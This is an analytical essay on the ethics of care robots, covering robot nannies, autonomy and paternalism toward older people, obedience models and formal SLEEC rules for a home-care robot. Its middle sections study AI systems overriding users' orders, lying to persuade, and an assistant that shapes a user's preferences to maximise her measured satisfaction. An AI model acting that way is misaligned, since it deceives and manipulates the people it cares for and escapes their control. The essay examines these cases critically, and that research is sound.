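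Experiments on monkeys come a little closer to the case of a machine carer. In the 1950s Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys alone with artificial mothers. The babies clung to a mother covered in soft cloth, even when a bare wire one supplied their milk, and they explored a new room more bravely when the cloth mother was present. But they grew up rocking and clutching themselves, and behaved abnormally towards other monkeys. In later work by Mason and Berkson, monkeys developed more normally if the cloth mother hung from the ceiling and swung. Monkeys that grew up with dogs did better still.

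Some responsiveness seems to help, and a robot would probably be better than almost no care. Sharkey and Sharkey accept robots as a last resort in places as bad as the Romanian orphanages, but they worry that managers elsewhere would use the same argument to buy robots when the children need more staff. Sparrow makes a very similar complaint about care homes.

### Whether parents would use robots this way

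In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson shares many of these concerns but thinks near-exclusive care is unlikely. No company wants to be liable for harming a child, so manufacturers will describe their robots as toys or monitors and print disclaimers on the box. Parents will notice that a robot keeps a child busy, as they did with television, and most will also realise that an adult still has to be nearby. In her view, the robot will change how much else that adult can do, or how many children they can manage.

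Bryson's prediction about manufacturers is plausible but doesn't protect the child much. The marketing website for the Hello Kitty robot recommended it for people without much time to stay with their child. One online reviewer wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end". Sharkey and Sharkey couldn't verify the reviews, and the claims later turned out to come from an independent marketing company rather than the manufacturer. That is consistent with Bryson's view of manufacturers, but the website would still have misled a parent who read it. Bryson herself expects parents to ignore official guidelines on robots, as they do with television.

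Bryson also warns, as her opponents had not, that some children may come to prefer robots because they are more predictable than people. A child who finds her friends confusing could spend more time with the machine, get less practice with friends, and find them more confusing still. As an adult she might say that she was perfectly content, so asking her then would do little to settle whether the arrangement had been good for her. Bryson doesn't assume that the preference would be bad for every child, because a reliable companion might also give some children stability and a sense of their own worth.

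In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied to Bryson and their other commentators that they had chosen the extreme case deliberately. Engineers often push a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. This is a reasonable way to find possible harms, but it doesn't show how likely they are, and working backwards requires evidence about moderate use, which Sharkey and Sharkey agreed was missing.

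Sharkey and Sharkey also changed their minds about how robot nannies would come into use. Blay Whitby, one of the commentators, had suggested that parents would start with good intentions and strict limits, then gradually relax those limits under the pressure of long working hours. Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that this was more likely than false advertising. Something similar happened with the Marquises' reminder robot when Brenda began leaving Brian alone with it. A parent who needed to run an errand while a child slept would be tempted to do the same.

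The commentators disagreed about how old children should be before robots look after them. Javier Movellan, a roboticist, urged caution with babies under one but thought older children would already have formed their main attachments. Another commentator would let robots mind children over five who would otherwise be at home alone. Zoll and Spielhagen considered even part-time care risky, because children are drawn into a relationship with a robot in a way they aren't with television. They wanted evidence that robots benefit children, not just that they do no harm.

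### What an attachment figure does

Some of this disagreement comes from treating attachment as a single thing that a robot either provides or doesn't. *Strange Carers* (Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt) distinguishes a child's bond with a carer from her *security* within it. A child who has a bond with a carer, among other things, prefers that person when she is frightened and would grieve if they disappeared. She is secure if she expects the carer to be available, responsive and competent, and so feels able to explore. A child can have a strong bond with a parent and still be insecure because the parent often doesn't come when she calls.

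They ask whether bonding with a robot would be better for a child than having no bond, and whether it would prepare her for later relationships with people. They say nobody knows enough to answer, though they don't expect robots to be competent as sole carers in the near term. A good carer also has to guide the child's attention, explain how things work, remove obstacles, and listen to her own explanations and improve on them. These tasks become more abstract as the child grows, so the problem remains after she can walk and talk.

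The other question is whether a part-time robot would make her insecure. Petters and colleagues compare the robot to a nurse and the parent to a doctor, because the robot has some freedom to act and a clear procedure for handing control back. They expect the child to attach to the parent, and her later development to depend mostly on that relationship. The main danger is then that if her parent sends the robot whenever she wants him, she may conclude that he isn't available, however well the robot performs. She can still count on him if he uses the robot to cook dinner and comes himself when she cries.

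This seems the most useful correction to the original argument, because it identifies something parents can change. It also means that testing the robot alone would miss much of the risk, because the same machine could be harmless in one home and harmful in another.

### A crib that responds to crying

Parents can already buy an automated crib that rocks when the baby cries, though it does much less than a robot nanny would. Wendell Wallach, another of the commentators, argued that a baby asleep in the arms of a rocking robot is unlikely to develop worse than one asleep alone in a crib. Sharkey and Sharkey agreed with him about rocking, but said that a robot could affect a baby badly in many other circumstances.

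Rocking sometimes stops a baby's crying by giving her what she wanted, but it may also stop the crying without doing so. Sue Gerhardt, whom Sharkey and Sharkey quote, points out that a bored baby needs distraction, a hungry one needs food, and rocking isn't much use to a baby whose foot is stuck.

Suppose that a baby cries 100 times at night in a month. The numbers here are invented.

| Reason for the cry | Cries | Stopped by the crib | Stopped by an "improved" crib |
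|---|---|---|---|
| Wants soothing | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Hungry | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| In pain or stuck | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 80 |

The improved crib stops 15 more cries, and in all 15 cases the baby needed something other than rocking. An engineer who counted only the cries that stopped would think it much better than the old one. Most hungry babies soon start crying again, so the harm is usually a short delay, but the delay could matter much more for a baby who is ill. A crib that rocked for a couple of minutes, then stopped and woke a parent if the crying continued or came back, would keep most of the benefit.

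The crib may also affect the parents. Petters and colleagues note that most people don't start out knowing how to look after a baby, and learn by trial and error and from the baby's reactions. Parents who sleep through 65 cries get less practice at telling a hungry cry from a tired one. But a parent who has slept for five hours is likely to be more patient in the morning. Babies with withdrawn or depressed mothers are more likely to form insecure attachments, so for an exhausted mother the sleep may matter more than the lost practice. A trial that measured only sleep and crying couldn't settle this. Researchers would need to follow the same babies for a year or so and assess their attachment to their parents.

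### Robots trained to support attachment

Newer robots can hold a conversation, and some developers now want them to support a child's emotional development directly. Kewalramani and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of robots in early intervention and found that the robots helped children practise imitating, taking turns and recognising emotions. Another team used a robot called Nao in speech therapy with five children, whose attention and motivation improved. These results are encouraging, but helping a child practise a skill in therapy is different from caring for the child. Kewalramani and colleagues also called for longer studies.

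In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) make attachment theory part of a robot's training. They recorded 128 pairs of carers and children aged 2 to 10 during play, meals, distress and reunions. In one illustration, the robot plays the character Harry Potter for a six-year-old who is discouraged by a puzzle. It suggests looking for the edge pieces, reminds her of a puzzle she finished last month, and praises her when she finds a corner. This is good support by the standards of attachment research because it helps her do the puzzle herself.

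The training method is less reassuring. Annotators rated possible replies from 1 to 7 for preference and from 0 to 4 for risk. The robot learns to favour replies with a high value of

preference − *w* × risk, where *w* = *w*₀ × (1 + uncertainty).

The weight on risk starts at 0.45, and the system adjusts it for each age group during training. In an invented example, a child wants to stop playing. A reply that begs her to stay scores 7 for preference and 3 for risk, and a friendly goodbye scores 5 and 0. At the starting weight, if the system is certain of the risk, the plea gets 7 − (0.45 × 3) = 5.65, which is higher than the goodbye's 5. If its uncertainty is 1, the weight doubles and the plea drops to 4.3, below the goodbye. The formula therefore penalises a risk least when the system is certain of it, although it makes sense to be careful when unsure. Wang and colleagues add a filter that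 replaces any reply above a set level of risk with a refusal, so the replies a child receives depend heavily on where they set that level.

They also built a benchmark of ten skills, on which their system scored 57.15% and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 50.57%. On the tasks about comforting a child and encouraging her to explore, their system scored 72.99%, not far below the human experts' 78.4%. These scores measure how well the system handles scenes that specialists have labelled, not what happens to a child who lives with the robot.

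Petters and colleagues stress that attachment exists partly to help a child become competent and independent. Researchers studying the six-year-old with the puzzle could check whether she starts her next puzzle without the robot, and whether she still goes to her father when she gets stuck.

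## When a care system should obey, persuade or override

Few people would think a father wronged his protesting six-year-old by strapping her into a car seat, but a carer would need a much better reason to do the same to a woman of 80 in equal danger. The woman has autonomy, which *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) defines as the ability to set goals in life and choose the means to them. The paper distinguishes autonomy from independence, which is the ability to act on those choices without anyone else's permission, help or money. A man who can't get out of bed alone has lost a lot of independence, but he keeps his autonomy if he decides when to get up and somebody helps him then.

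Paternalism is acting against or without a person's choice for that person's own good. It comes in degrees. Suppose a woman with poor balance sets off for the kitchen and tells her robot to leave her walking frame where it is. The robot could respond in these ways, listed roughly in order of how much they interfere with her.

| Response | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Comply | Leaves the frame and lets her go |
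| Ask again | Offers the frame once more when she reaches the door |
| Explain | Tells her that the kitchen floor is wet |
| Persuade | Points out that she could carry her tea back on the frame's tray |
| Inform someone | Sends her daughter a message |
| Refuse to help | Won't switch the kettle on until she takes the frame |
| Use force | Blocks the doorway |

The first four leave the decision with her, provided the robot eventually stops asking. A nurse who is refused three times usually gives up, but a machine doesn't get tired and could ask every two minutes until the woman gives in, so whoever configures it has to set a limit. When the robot tries to persuade her, it also has to give her true reasons, not lie to her as Frank's robot did.

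The order of the last three depends on the person. Some people would much rather go without tea than have their daughter told. Refusing to help is also much harsher on someone who relies on the robot. The refusal is a nuisance if the woman can work the kettle herself, but close to force if she can't.

### Putting autonomy first

Sorell and Draper developed their framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a companion for frail older people living alone. The framework covers only people who have capacity. It lists six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety.

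Sorell and Draper argue that older people should have the same freedom as younger adults to run their own lives, because age alone doesn't make someone less able to do so. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, but she doesn't normally get to decide whom he sees, even if she disapproves. Younger people who are forgetful or can't walk far also keep the right to make their own mistakes. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, Sorell and Draper think the robot should let her get up and let her switch off its prompts.

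They extend this to emergencies. A competent woman who falls and thinks she can cope may not be having an emergency, so they prefer that sensors alert her rather than an outsider. If the flat floods, the robot can shut off the water and then ask her what to do next.

The framework has exceptions. A robot shouldn't drop someone over a balcony, even if they ask it to. It should stop what it is doing if the user falls or their vital signs suddenly change, and it may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for intervening to stay high.

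The framework's reason for the balcony exception is that the robot normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent. But the same reason would justify overriding a person who refuses a walking frame, which the framework isn't meant to allow, because the robot can't tell whether that refusal is competent either. The cases differ in the harm a wrong guess would cause, which is a bruise for the walking frame and death for the balcony. The framework therefore depends on weighing harms by their probability, but it gives no method for doing so.

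Sorell and Draper would also let a robot refuse tasks that the user could reasonably do herself, since doing them may keep her mobile. They would agree this with her when the robot arrives. Enforcing the agreement is harder. A public funder can fairly take back an exercise machine that nobody uses, but taking back the robot would also leave her without its help fetching drinks and connecting video calls.

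### What older people and carers thought

The ACCOMPANY researchers then put these conflicts to 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. As Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, explain, the 123 participants were older people aged 62 to 95, professional carers, or relatives and friends who gave care unpaid. Every group discussed the same four invented cases:

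- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and resists the robot's efforts to get her moving.
- Frank, 89, is isolated, and his daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum.
- Nina, 70, is rude to her daughter and her carers, so the robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude.
- Louis, 75, plays poker online through the robot and won't let it tell his family when he falls.

Participants mostly put autonomy first, with an exception for serious harm. Many thought Louis could gamble with his own money as long as he had capacity. In the story, he had also fallen and lain on the floor so long that he got a bladder infection. Most participants wanted the robot to call for help if he stayed down after a fall, regardless of his instructions. They generally hoped people would settle disagreements by compromise and persuasion, and many doubted that a robot could persuade anyone. Some were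 alarmed by the idea of a robot withholding help.

The researchers wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between their six values and recruited mostly from the project's own user panels, so it is not very surprising that the participants recognised those values. The participants' insistence on an alarm for Louis is more informative, because it went further than the framework did.

Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers can limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This is appealing in Marie's case, because if six weeks of unwelcome prompts healed her ulcers, she might be able to go where she liked for years. But the argument depends on predicting her future health. If the prompts don't work, the robot will have spoiled six weeks of her life for nothing. Even if they do work, at 95 she might not have many years to enjoy the benefit.

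The restriction also needs an end date. Without one, a home could use the same argument to keep a frail woman indoors permanently, since staying in on any given day makes her more likely to be able to walk the next day.

Jenkins and Draper also give more weight to carers than Sorell and Draper did, who put the burden of proof on carers who wanted to veto an older person's decision. Jenkins and Draper hold that if Louis's family would inherit his debts, their interest in avoiding them matters more than his interest in playing poker. Some of the older participants agreed that his children's interests counted, while some professionals suspected the children of protecting their inheritance. Stopping Louis for this reason protects his family rather than him, so it isn't paternalism. A family that wants to stop him for this reason should say so, and shouldn't program the robot to tell him it is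 for his own good.

### Robots that report on people

Older participants were the most willing group to let the robot pass health information to professionals, even though they were the ones it would watch. Some still objected, and one called it unethical. A professional carer suggested a gentler method, in which the nurse and the older person look at the robot's printout together, instead of the robot announcing that the older person ignored it three times.

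Relatives are a harder case. Medical confidentiality suggests that the robot shouldn't send them health information. But if it takes over the notes a daughter used to make, she loses information. Jenkins and Draper warn that relatives who feel displaced may resent the robot and do less, which would leave the older person with less care and less company.

The robot could also report on carers. Jenkins and Draper think it legitimate to use the robot to catch a relative who gives an old man whisky to stop him complaining, or staff who neglect him. Some professional carers disliked the idea of a machine in the home that someone could use against them. The older person may also trust her carers less if she knows a robot is checking on them.

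Reporting conflicts with companionship, because someone may stop confiding in a robot if it repeats what she says. Jenkins and Draper would put safety first, partly because systematic reviews have found only weak evidence that companion robots work. Putting safety first seems reasonable if she accepted the robot as a monitor, but it is harder to defend if she accepted it as company and nobody told her it would report to a nurse. She could choose the settings herself, but Jenkins and Draper point out that a domineering relative could then change them too.

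### How much control people want

For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city. They showed them videos of three robots: ElliQ, which talks and makes suggestions; Vector, a small toy-like vehicle; and Biscuit, a furry robot dog. Many found ElliQ irritating and too assertive, especially if they found human company tiring. But several lonely participants liked it, and one said she would buy such a robot. Biscuit was more popular, partly because people felt they could control it. One man liked the idea of turning it on only when he wanted company.

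Some participants worried about the effects of accepting help. Jerry, 78, did odd jobs for a café to get himself moving, and didn't want a device to switch his lights on because it could make him lazier. Carmen, 82, imagined a visitor catching her talking to a robot and deciding it was time for her to move on. She was half joking, but if she was right, accepting help from a robot could lead to her losing her home.

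Coghlan and colleagues explain the different reactions to ElliQ with the idea of *relational autonomy*, which means a person making their own decisions with the kind of support they want. The same reminder can support one person's autonomy and intrude on another's. The researchers suggest a device might wait until someone has forgotten a tablet before reminding her, and then offer her ways to remember next time.

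The participants watched videos about a minute long, two of them in the style of advertisements, and needed little more than help with the cleaning. Somebody who can't lift a spoon has far more at stake, because she may have no way to push aside a mouthful that a feeding robot brings too soon. Interviews with people who live independently can't establish whether she would want much tighter control than Carmen or Jerry, or would gladly give some up to eat without a carer beside her.

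### A robot that corrects mistaken orders

People sometimes order things they don't really want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) built a mathematical model of a robot that takes this into account. At each step a person gives an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both have the same aim, which is to get the person as much *reward* as possible. The reward from an action is a weighted sum,

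reward = *θ*₁*φ*₁ + *θ*₂*φ*₂ + …,

where each *φ* is a feature of the action, such as how sweet a drink is, and each *θ* is how much the person cares about that feature. She knows her own weights. The robot doesn't, and has to infer them from her orders.

Her orders are imperfect evidence because she is *noisily rational*, meaning she usually orders the better option but sometimes slips. The chance that she orders an option is proportional to exp(value/*β*), where *β* measures how erratic she is. She almost always orders the best option if *β* is close to zero, and orders almost at random if it is very large.

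In an invented example, tea is worth 3 to her, coffee is worth 1, and *β* is 2. She orders tea with probability e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 73%. A *blindly obedient* robot brings whatever she orders, so it brings her the worse drink 27% of the time. A robot that has learned her taste always brings tea, so its *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, is 0.73. Its *autonomy advantage*, the average extra reward compared with obeying, is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 per drink.

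Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has the right model of a person and makes the best use of it, it never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it does better if the person isn't perfectly rational. In the long run, it gains most with the people who make the most mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less informative. Taken literally, this means a care robot should eventually disobey people with dementia more than anyone else.

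The robot's performance depends heavily on having the right model. Suppose that the woman orders coffee whenever her sister visits, because her sister drinks it. If the robot's list of features includes nothing about visitors, it will treat these orders as mistakes and bring tea. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than those that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

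They also propose a test in which the robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how many its model can explain. If many don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This is good advice for care, where a designer will nearly always have missed something, such as one resident's hatred of the shower spray.

The model also omits the value of being obeyed. Its rewards depend only on which drink she gets, not on whether she asked for it. If being overruled about her own drink reduces her reward by more than 2, the robot should bring the coffee even when it is certain she would prefer the taste of tea.

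The model is now mainly of historical interest, partly because it assumes that a person's weights never change. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who helped develop it, later studied what happens when preferences can change. Researchers still cite the model, for example in *When Robots Say No* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for ethical disobedience by robots.

### A refused tablet

When someone refuses medication, the robot has to allow for the possibility that the refusal is competent. Suppose a man won't take the heart tablet his robot brings him. To use invented numbers, overriding his refusal prevents a harm of 5 if it isn't competent, perhaps because he thinks the tablet is poison. If it is competent, overriding it causes a harm of 10, because it wrongs him and he loses trust in his carers.

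Let *p* be the probability that the refusal is competent. On average, overriding gains 5 × (1 − *p*) and loses 10 × *p*. It beats accepting the refusal only if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires *p* to be below one third. If the robot estimates *p* at one half, it should accept his refusal.

The result is sensible, but the method goes wrong when more is at stake. The threshold is the harm the tablet would prevent, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of overriding a competent refusal. If the tablet would prevent a harm of 90, the threshold rises to 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9, and a system that was 80% sure the man knew what he was doing would still override him. Many people would object that a man who understands his illness and has had enough of tablets can refuse them, however much they would help him. The calculation instead lets a large enough benefit outweigh his right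 to refuse.

An infinite penalty for overriding a competent refusal would make every override wrong unless *p*, the probability that the refusal is competent, was exactly zero. Nobody is ever that certain, so staff could never treat a delirious man who refused care because he took the nurse for a burglar.

The calculation is better used to decide how much effort to put into finding out whether he is competent. Once somebody knows that he is, his veto should apply. Suppose the robot can call a nurse who can tell whether the refusal is competent, and that calling her counts as a loss of 1. She accepts the refusal if it is competent and otherwise finds a way to prevent the harm. Calling her is then worth 5 × (1 − *p*) − 1 on average.

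| Probability that the refusal is competent | Accept it | Override it | Call the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0 | −8.5 | −0.5 |

Calling the nurse is the best option whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.8. If the harm is 90, the range extends almost to 0.99. Higher stakes therefore make the robot call her more often, but they no longer take away a competent man's right to refuse.

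When *p* is below 0.1, the calculation still implies overriding him without asking anyone. This is a poor rule for a machine, because *p* is only the machine's estimate and may rest on speech it has misheard. A badly designed system might also treat his refusal as strong evidence of incapacity, so that he would seem incompetent whenever he disagreed with it. English law forbids carers to make this mistake. With most tablets there is time to fetch someone, so a designer can build the robot without the ability to override him.

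The nurse may also learn something that is missing from the table. If the man spits out his tablets because they make him dizzy, the right response may be a different tablet.

### Preferences that the carer shapes

A robot could also get fewer refusals by changing what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

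The standard mathematical model of such systems uses a single fixed reward function to score every action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with one reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and the AI's actions can change her state of mind. The designer must then choose which of these functions to use to score the AI's actions.

Suppose a robot can, each evening, either help a care home resident get to choir or keep her company in her room. At first she rates choir at 2 and an evening in at −2. After ten evenings in, she loses interest in choir and rates an evening in at 3. The robot scores each evening by how she feels at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*.

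| Robot plans for | Choir every evening | Evenings in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 evenings | 30 × 2 = 60 | (10 × −2) + (20 × 3) = 40 |
| 60 evenings | 60 × 2 = 120 | (10 × −2) + (50 × 3) = 130 |

A care robot that plans one month ahead takes a resident to choir, while one that plans two months ahead keeps her in until she stops minding. Nobody programmed the second robot to change what she wants, and by the third month she would seem content to the staff. But planning only for the short term doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it brings immediate rewards. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention today but reduces trust later.

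The designer could instead score every evening by her original wishes. The robot would then keep taking her to choir long after she had genuinely grown tired of it. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, and it resembles what happens to a vegetarian whose dietary record nobody reviews. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks influence the person wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

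One objective they propose allows only behaviour that the person would prefer to having no AI help, whichever state of mind she was in. A reminder about her tablets might pass this test. But no help is an odd baseline for someone who depends on help. If she can't get to choir alone, a robot that did nothing would also leave her in her room, and she might lose interest in choir just as fast.

### Judging the machine by its role

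Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. They do this partly by following the norms of a role. A good care assistant helps residents get to choir because that is part of her job, and she keeps offering after a resident has stayed in for a few listless evenings. A designer could align a robot with norms like these instead of with the resident's preferences. The norms wouldn't change with the resident's mood, and her family could read them.

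Choosing a care robot's role is difficult because a robot that fetches drinks, takes blood pressure and chats may act as servant, nurse and companion in a single morning. Sorell and Draper compare a care robot to each of these human helpers. A servant does as he is told and keeps household matters private. A nurse has her own ideas about how much help to give, and the patient sometimes has to accommodate her. The paid companions of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England were somewhere between friends and servants, and their own wishes counted for very little.

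People can also pick whichever role gives the answer they want, as Jenkins and Draper noticed when participants who disliked the idea of the robot objecting to rudeness insisted that it was only a machine. A written agreement, which many participants wanted anyway, could assign the robot a role for each task. Louis's robot might act as his servant when he plays poker and as a nurse when it takes his blood pressure. He should be able to reopen the agreement, since he may not know what living with the robot is like until he has tried it.

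Some established norms are also bad. At some of the nursing homes in the 2026 inspection reports, staff seem to have sedated difficult residents as an ordinary part of the job, and a robot that learned its role from them would have learned to do the same. Residents and outside inspectors therefore need a say in what the robot's role includes.

Human roles also depend on people knowing when to break the rules. A nurse who had promised Louis not to tell his family about his falls would still ring them if she found him unconscious. The robot will ring them only if somebody has written that exception into its instructions.

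## Writing care norms as rules a machine can follow

Anyone writing an exception for Louis, who didn't want his family told about his falls, first has to find out what residents, staff and families want from the robot. A list of principles isn't enough, because people in a nursing home may all agree that the robot should respect privacy and still disagree about whether it should knock and come in or wait at the door.

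### Collecting values

Van Wynsberghe's *care-centred value-sensitive design* examines a robot through the care it will take part in. The designer describes the setting, the care task, the people involved and the type of robot, then asks how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity appear in the task. These four values are adapted from Tronto's ethics of care. If a robot will bathe a man, for example, the designer should ask who will now notice a bruise on his hip.

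Van Wynsberghe's method was widely praised but rarely used. Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, knew of no earlier empirical study that had followed it. They tried it in Austria with ten care workers and residents, who described good care in their own terms instead of starting from the method's four values. One theme was the care workers' need to look after themselves, which isn't among those values.

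Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, interviewed 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about one robot job, which was to find a nursing home resident, remind her of a therapy appointment and walk her there. For each part of the job, participants picked the three values that mattered most from cards naming 14. They also raised eight values that weren't on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy came far down the list.

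These counts are a poor guide to how much weight each value should have. Autonomy mostly came up when people discussed a resident refusing therapy, and every group agreed that her refusal should take priority.

The disagreements are more useful to a designer. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate a resident before accepting her refusal. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but a caregiver objected that some of them can't judge the danger. One resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. A resident expected the robot to keep what she told it confidential, but caregivers wanted to hear about residents' physical and psychological condition. The study covered one home and a robot that nobody there had lived with, so people may change their minds. Whoever writes the rules still has to settle each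 of these points, including how many times the robot may ask.

### From values to rules

One way to write such rules is the SLEEC approach, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process with five stages:

1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do.
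2. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, users and others write the rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Developers build the rules into the robot.
5. Software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules.

If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. If that doesn't help, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it keeps a harmful robot out of people's homes, though a company that has already spent its budget may not welcome it.

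Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the user cooks pasta, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. The stage 1 list of capabilities separates *events*, such as a smoke alarm going off, from *measures*, which the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. Making this list already raises questions about norms. A camera that detects falls also films the user undressing, and a robot that can tell when somebody is ill needs a way to fetch help.

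In stage 2, the group starts with a principle, chooses a proxy for it, and links the proxy to something the robot can detect. For autonomy, the proxy is assent, which the robot detects by listening to what the user says. Each rule then has this form:

*when* trigger *and* condition, *then* response *within* time limit, *unless* exception, *then* other response.

Every rule must have a trigger, which is an event, and a response. It can also have a condition, which depends on measures, and exceptions, which the SLEEC literature calls "defeaters". An exception can have its own response. If it has none, the rule doesn't apply when the exception is true. When several exceptions are true, the last one written takes precedence.

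Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse a nursing home rule with two exceptions. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. In logic, this becomes

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*).

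Here *a* means that she asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are to open the curtains (*o*), to keep them closed (*n*) and to explain (*s*). Each bracket covers one situation, so a program can work out the robot's duty from what it senses. The order of the exceptions matters because, if distress came before undress, the robot would have to keep the curtains closed for a resident who was both undressed and distressed.

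Troquard and colleagues also point out that "unless" implies less than people think. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she attends when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. A rule therefore has to specify what the robot should do when the exception applies, and for how long.

### A person on the floor

Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI.

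| Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime arrives | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

In stage 3, software found two faults in the fall rule, although the rule looks reasonable because it gets help to people who want it and respects those who don't.

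One tool compares the rules in pairs. It translates them into a process algebra, a mathematical language for sequences of events, in which clock ticks count as events. A model checker then searches for sequences in which a robot can't obey both rules. Suppose a man falls and doesn't assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute after his fall, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth, so the robot can't avoid breaking one of the rules.

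The paper's text gives the ban as three minutes, but its table of rules gives four. The text also describes a clash whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which seems too broad. If the ban lasts four minutes and the alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot still has half a minute to call once the ban ends. The rules are impossible to obey together only if the alarm sounds in roughly the first two minutes, or the first minute if the ban lasts three minutes.

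The other tool, LEGOS, translates the whole set of rules into logic. It also takes a list of things the robot must still be able to do and a list of things that must never happen. It found no sequence of events in which the robot calls for help when a person is lying unresponsive on the floor. An unconscious person can't assent, so the exception applies and the robot may not call an ambulance for the people who most need one.

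LEGOS could find this fault only because the robot's stated purpose included helping an unconscious person on the floor, since rules that leave the person there can still be consistent with each other.

Faults like these seem to be common. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that eight specialists, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules with the tool's help. The tool found 40 faults, or about one for every six rules. Its early version gave users too much detail, so the researchers shortened its explanations. All four people who tried both versions fixed faults faster with the new one, although it also added autocomplete, which may have helped.

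Calinescu and colleagues repair ALMI's fall rule with two changes. They cut the ban to one minute, so that the robot can still meet the two-minute deadline for smoke. They also apply the ban only if the person is responsive, which requires a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
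| Clearly refuses | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | Do not call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Answers, but is too confused to agree | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |

### Testing the repair

The repaired rule doesn't cover what happens after the minute ends. The exception's response replaces the ordinary one, so from then on the robot has no duty either to call or to hold off. It would comply with the rule whether it called an ambulance after 61 seconds against a competent woman's wishes or left her on the floor all night. If she refuses help and then passes out three minutes later, the rule doesn't require the robot to check again unless its software happens to report a new fall.

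The length of the ban is also hard to defend. It shrank from four minutes to one because it clashed with the rule about smoke, and nobody had argued that a refusal should count for only one minute. It would make more sense to keep the longer ban and lift it when the smoke alarm sounds, since refusing an ambulance for a bruise doesn't mean refusing the fire brigade.

Shortening the ban doesn't fully remove the clash either. Suppose the alarm sounds first and the robot, which has two minutes to call, hasn't called yet. After a minute and a half, the woman trips on her way to the kitchen and says she doesn't want help. The ban now runs until two and a half minutes after the alarm, half a minute past the deadline for the call. A robot that always calls as soon as it hears the alarm will avoid this, but the rule allows it to wait.

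Confusion is a harder problem. A woman who has hit her head may tell the robot that she is waiting for the bus. Because she is responsive and hasn't agreed to a call for help, the robot treats her the same as someone who has thought about it and refused. The developers could add a measure of her capacity to decide, but that would be much harder for a robot to assess than whether she is on the floor.

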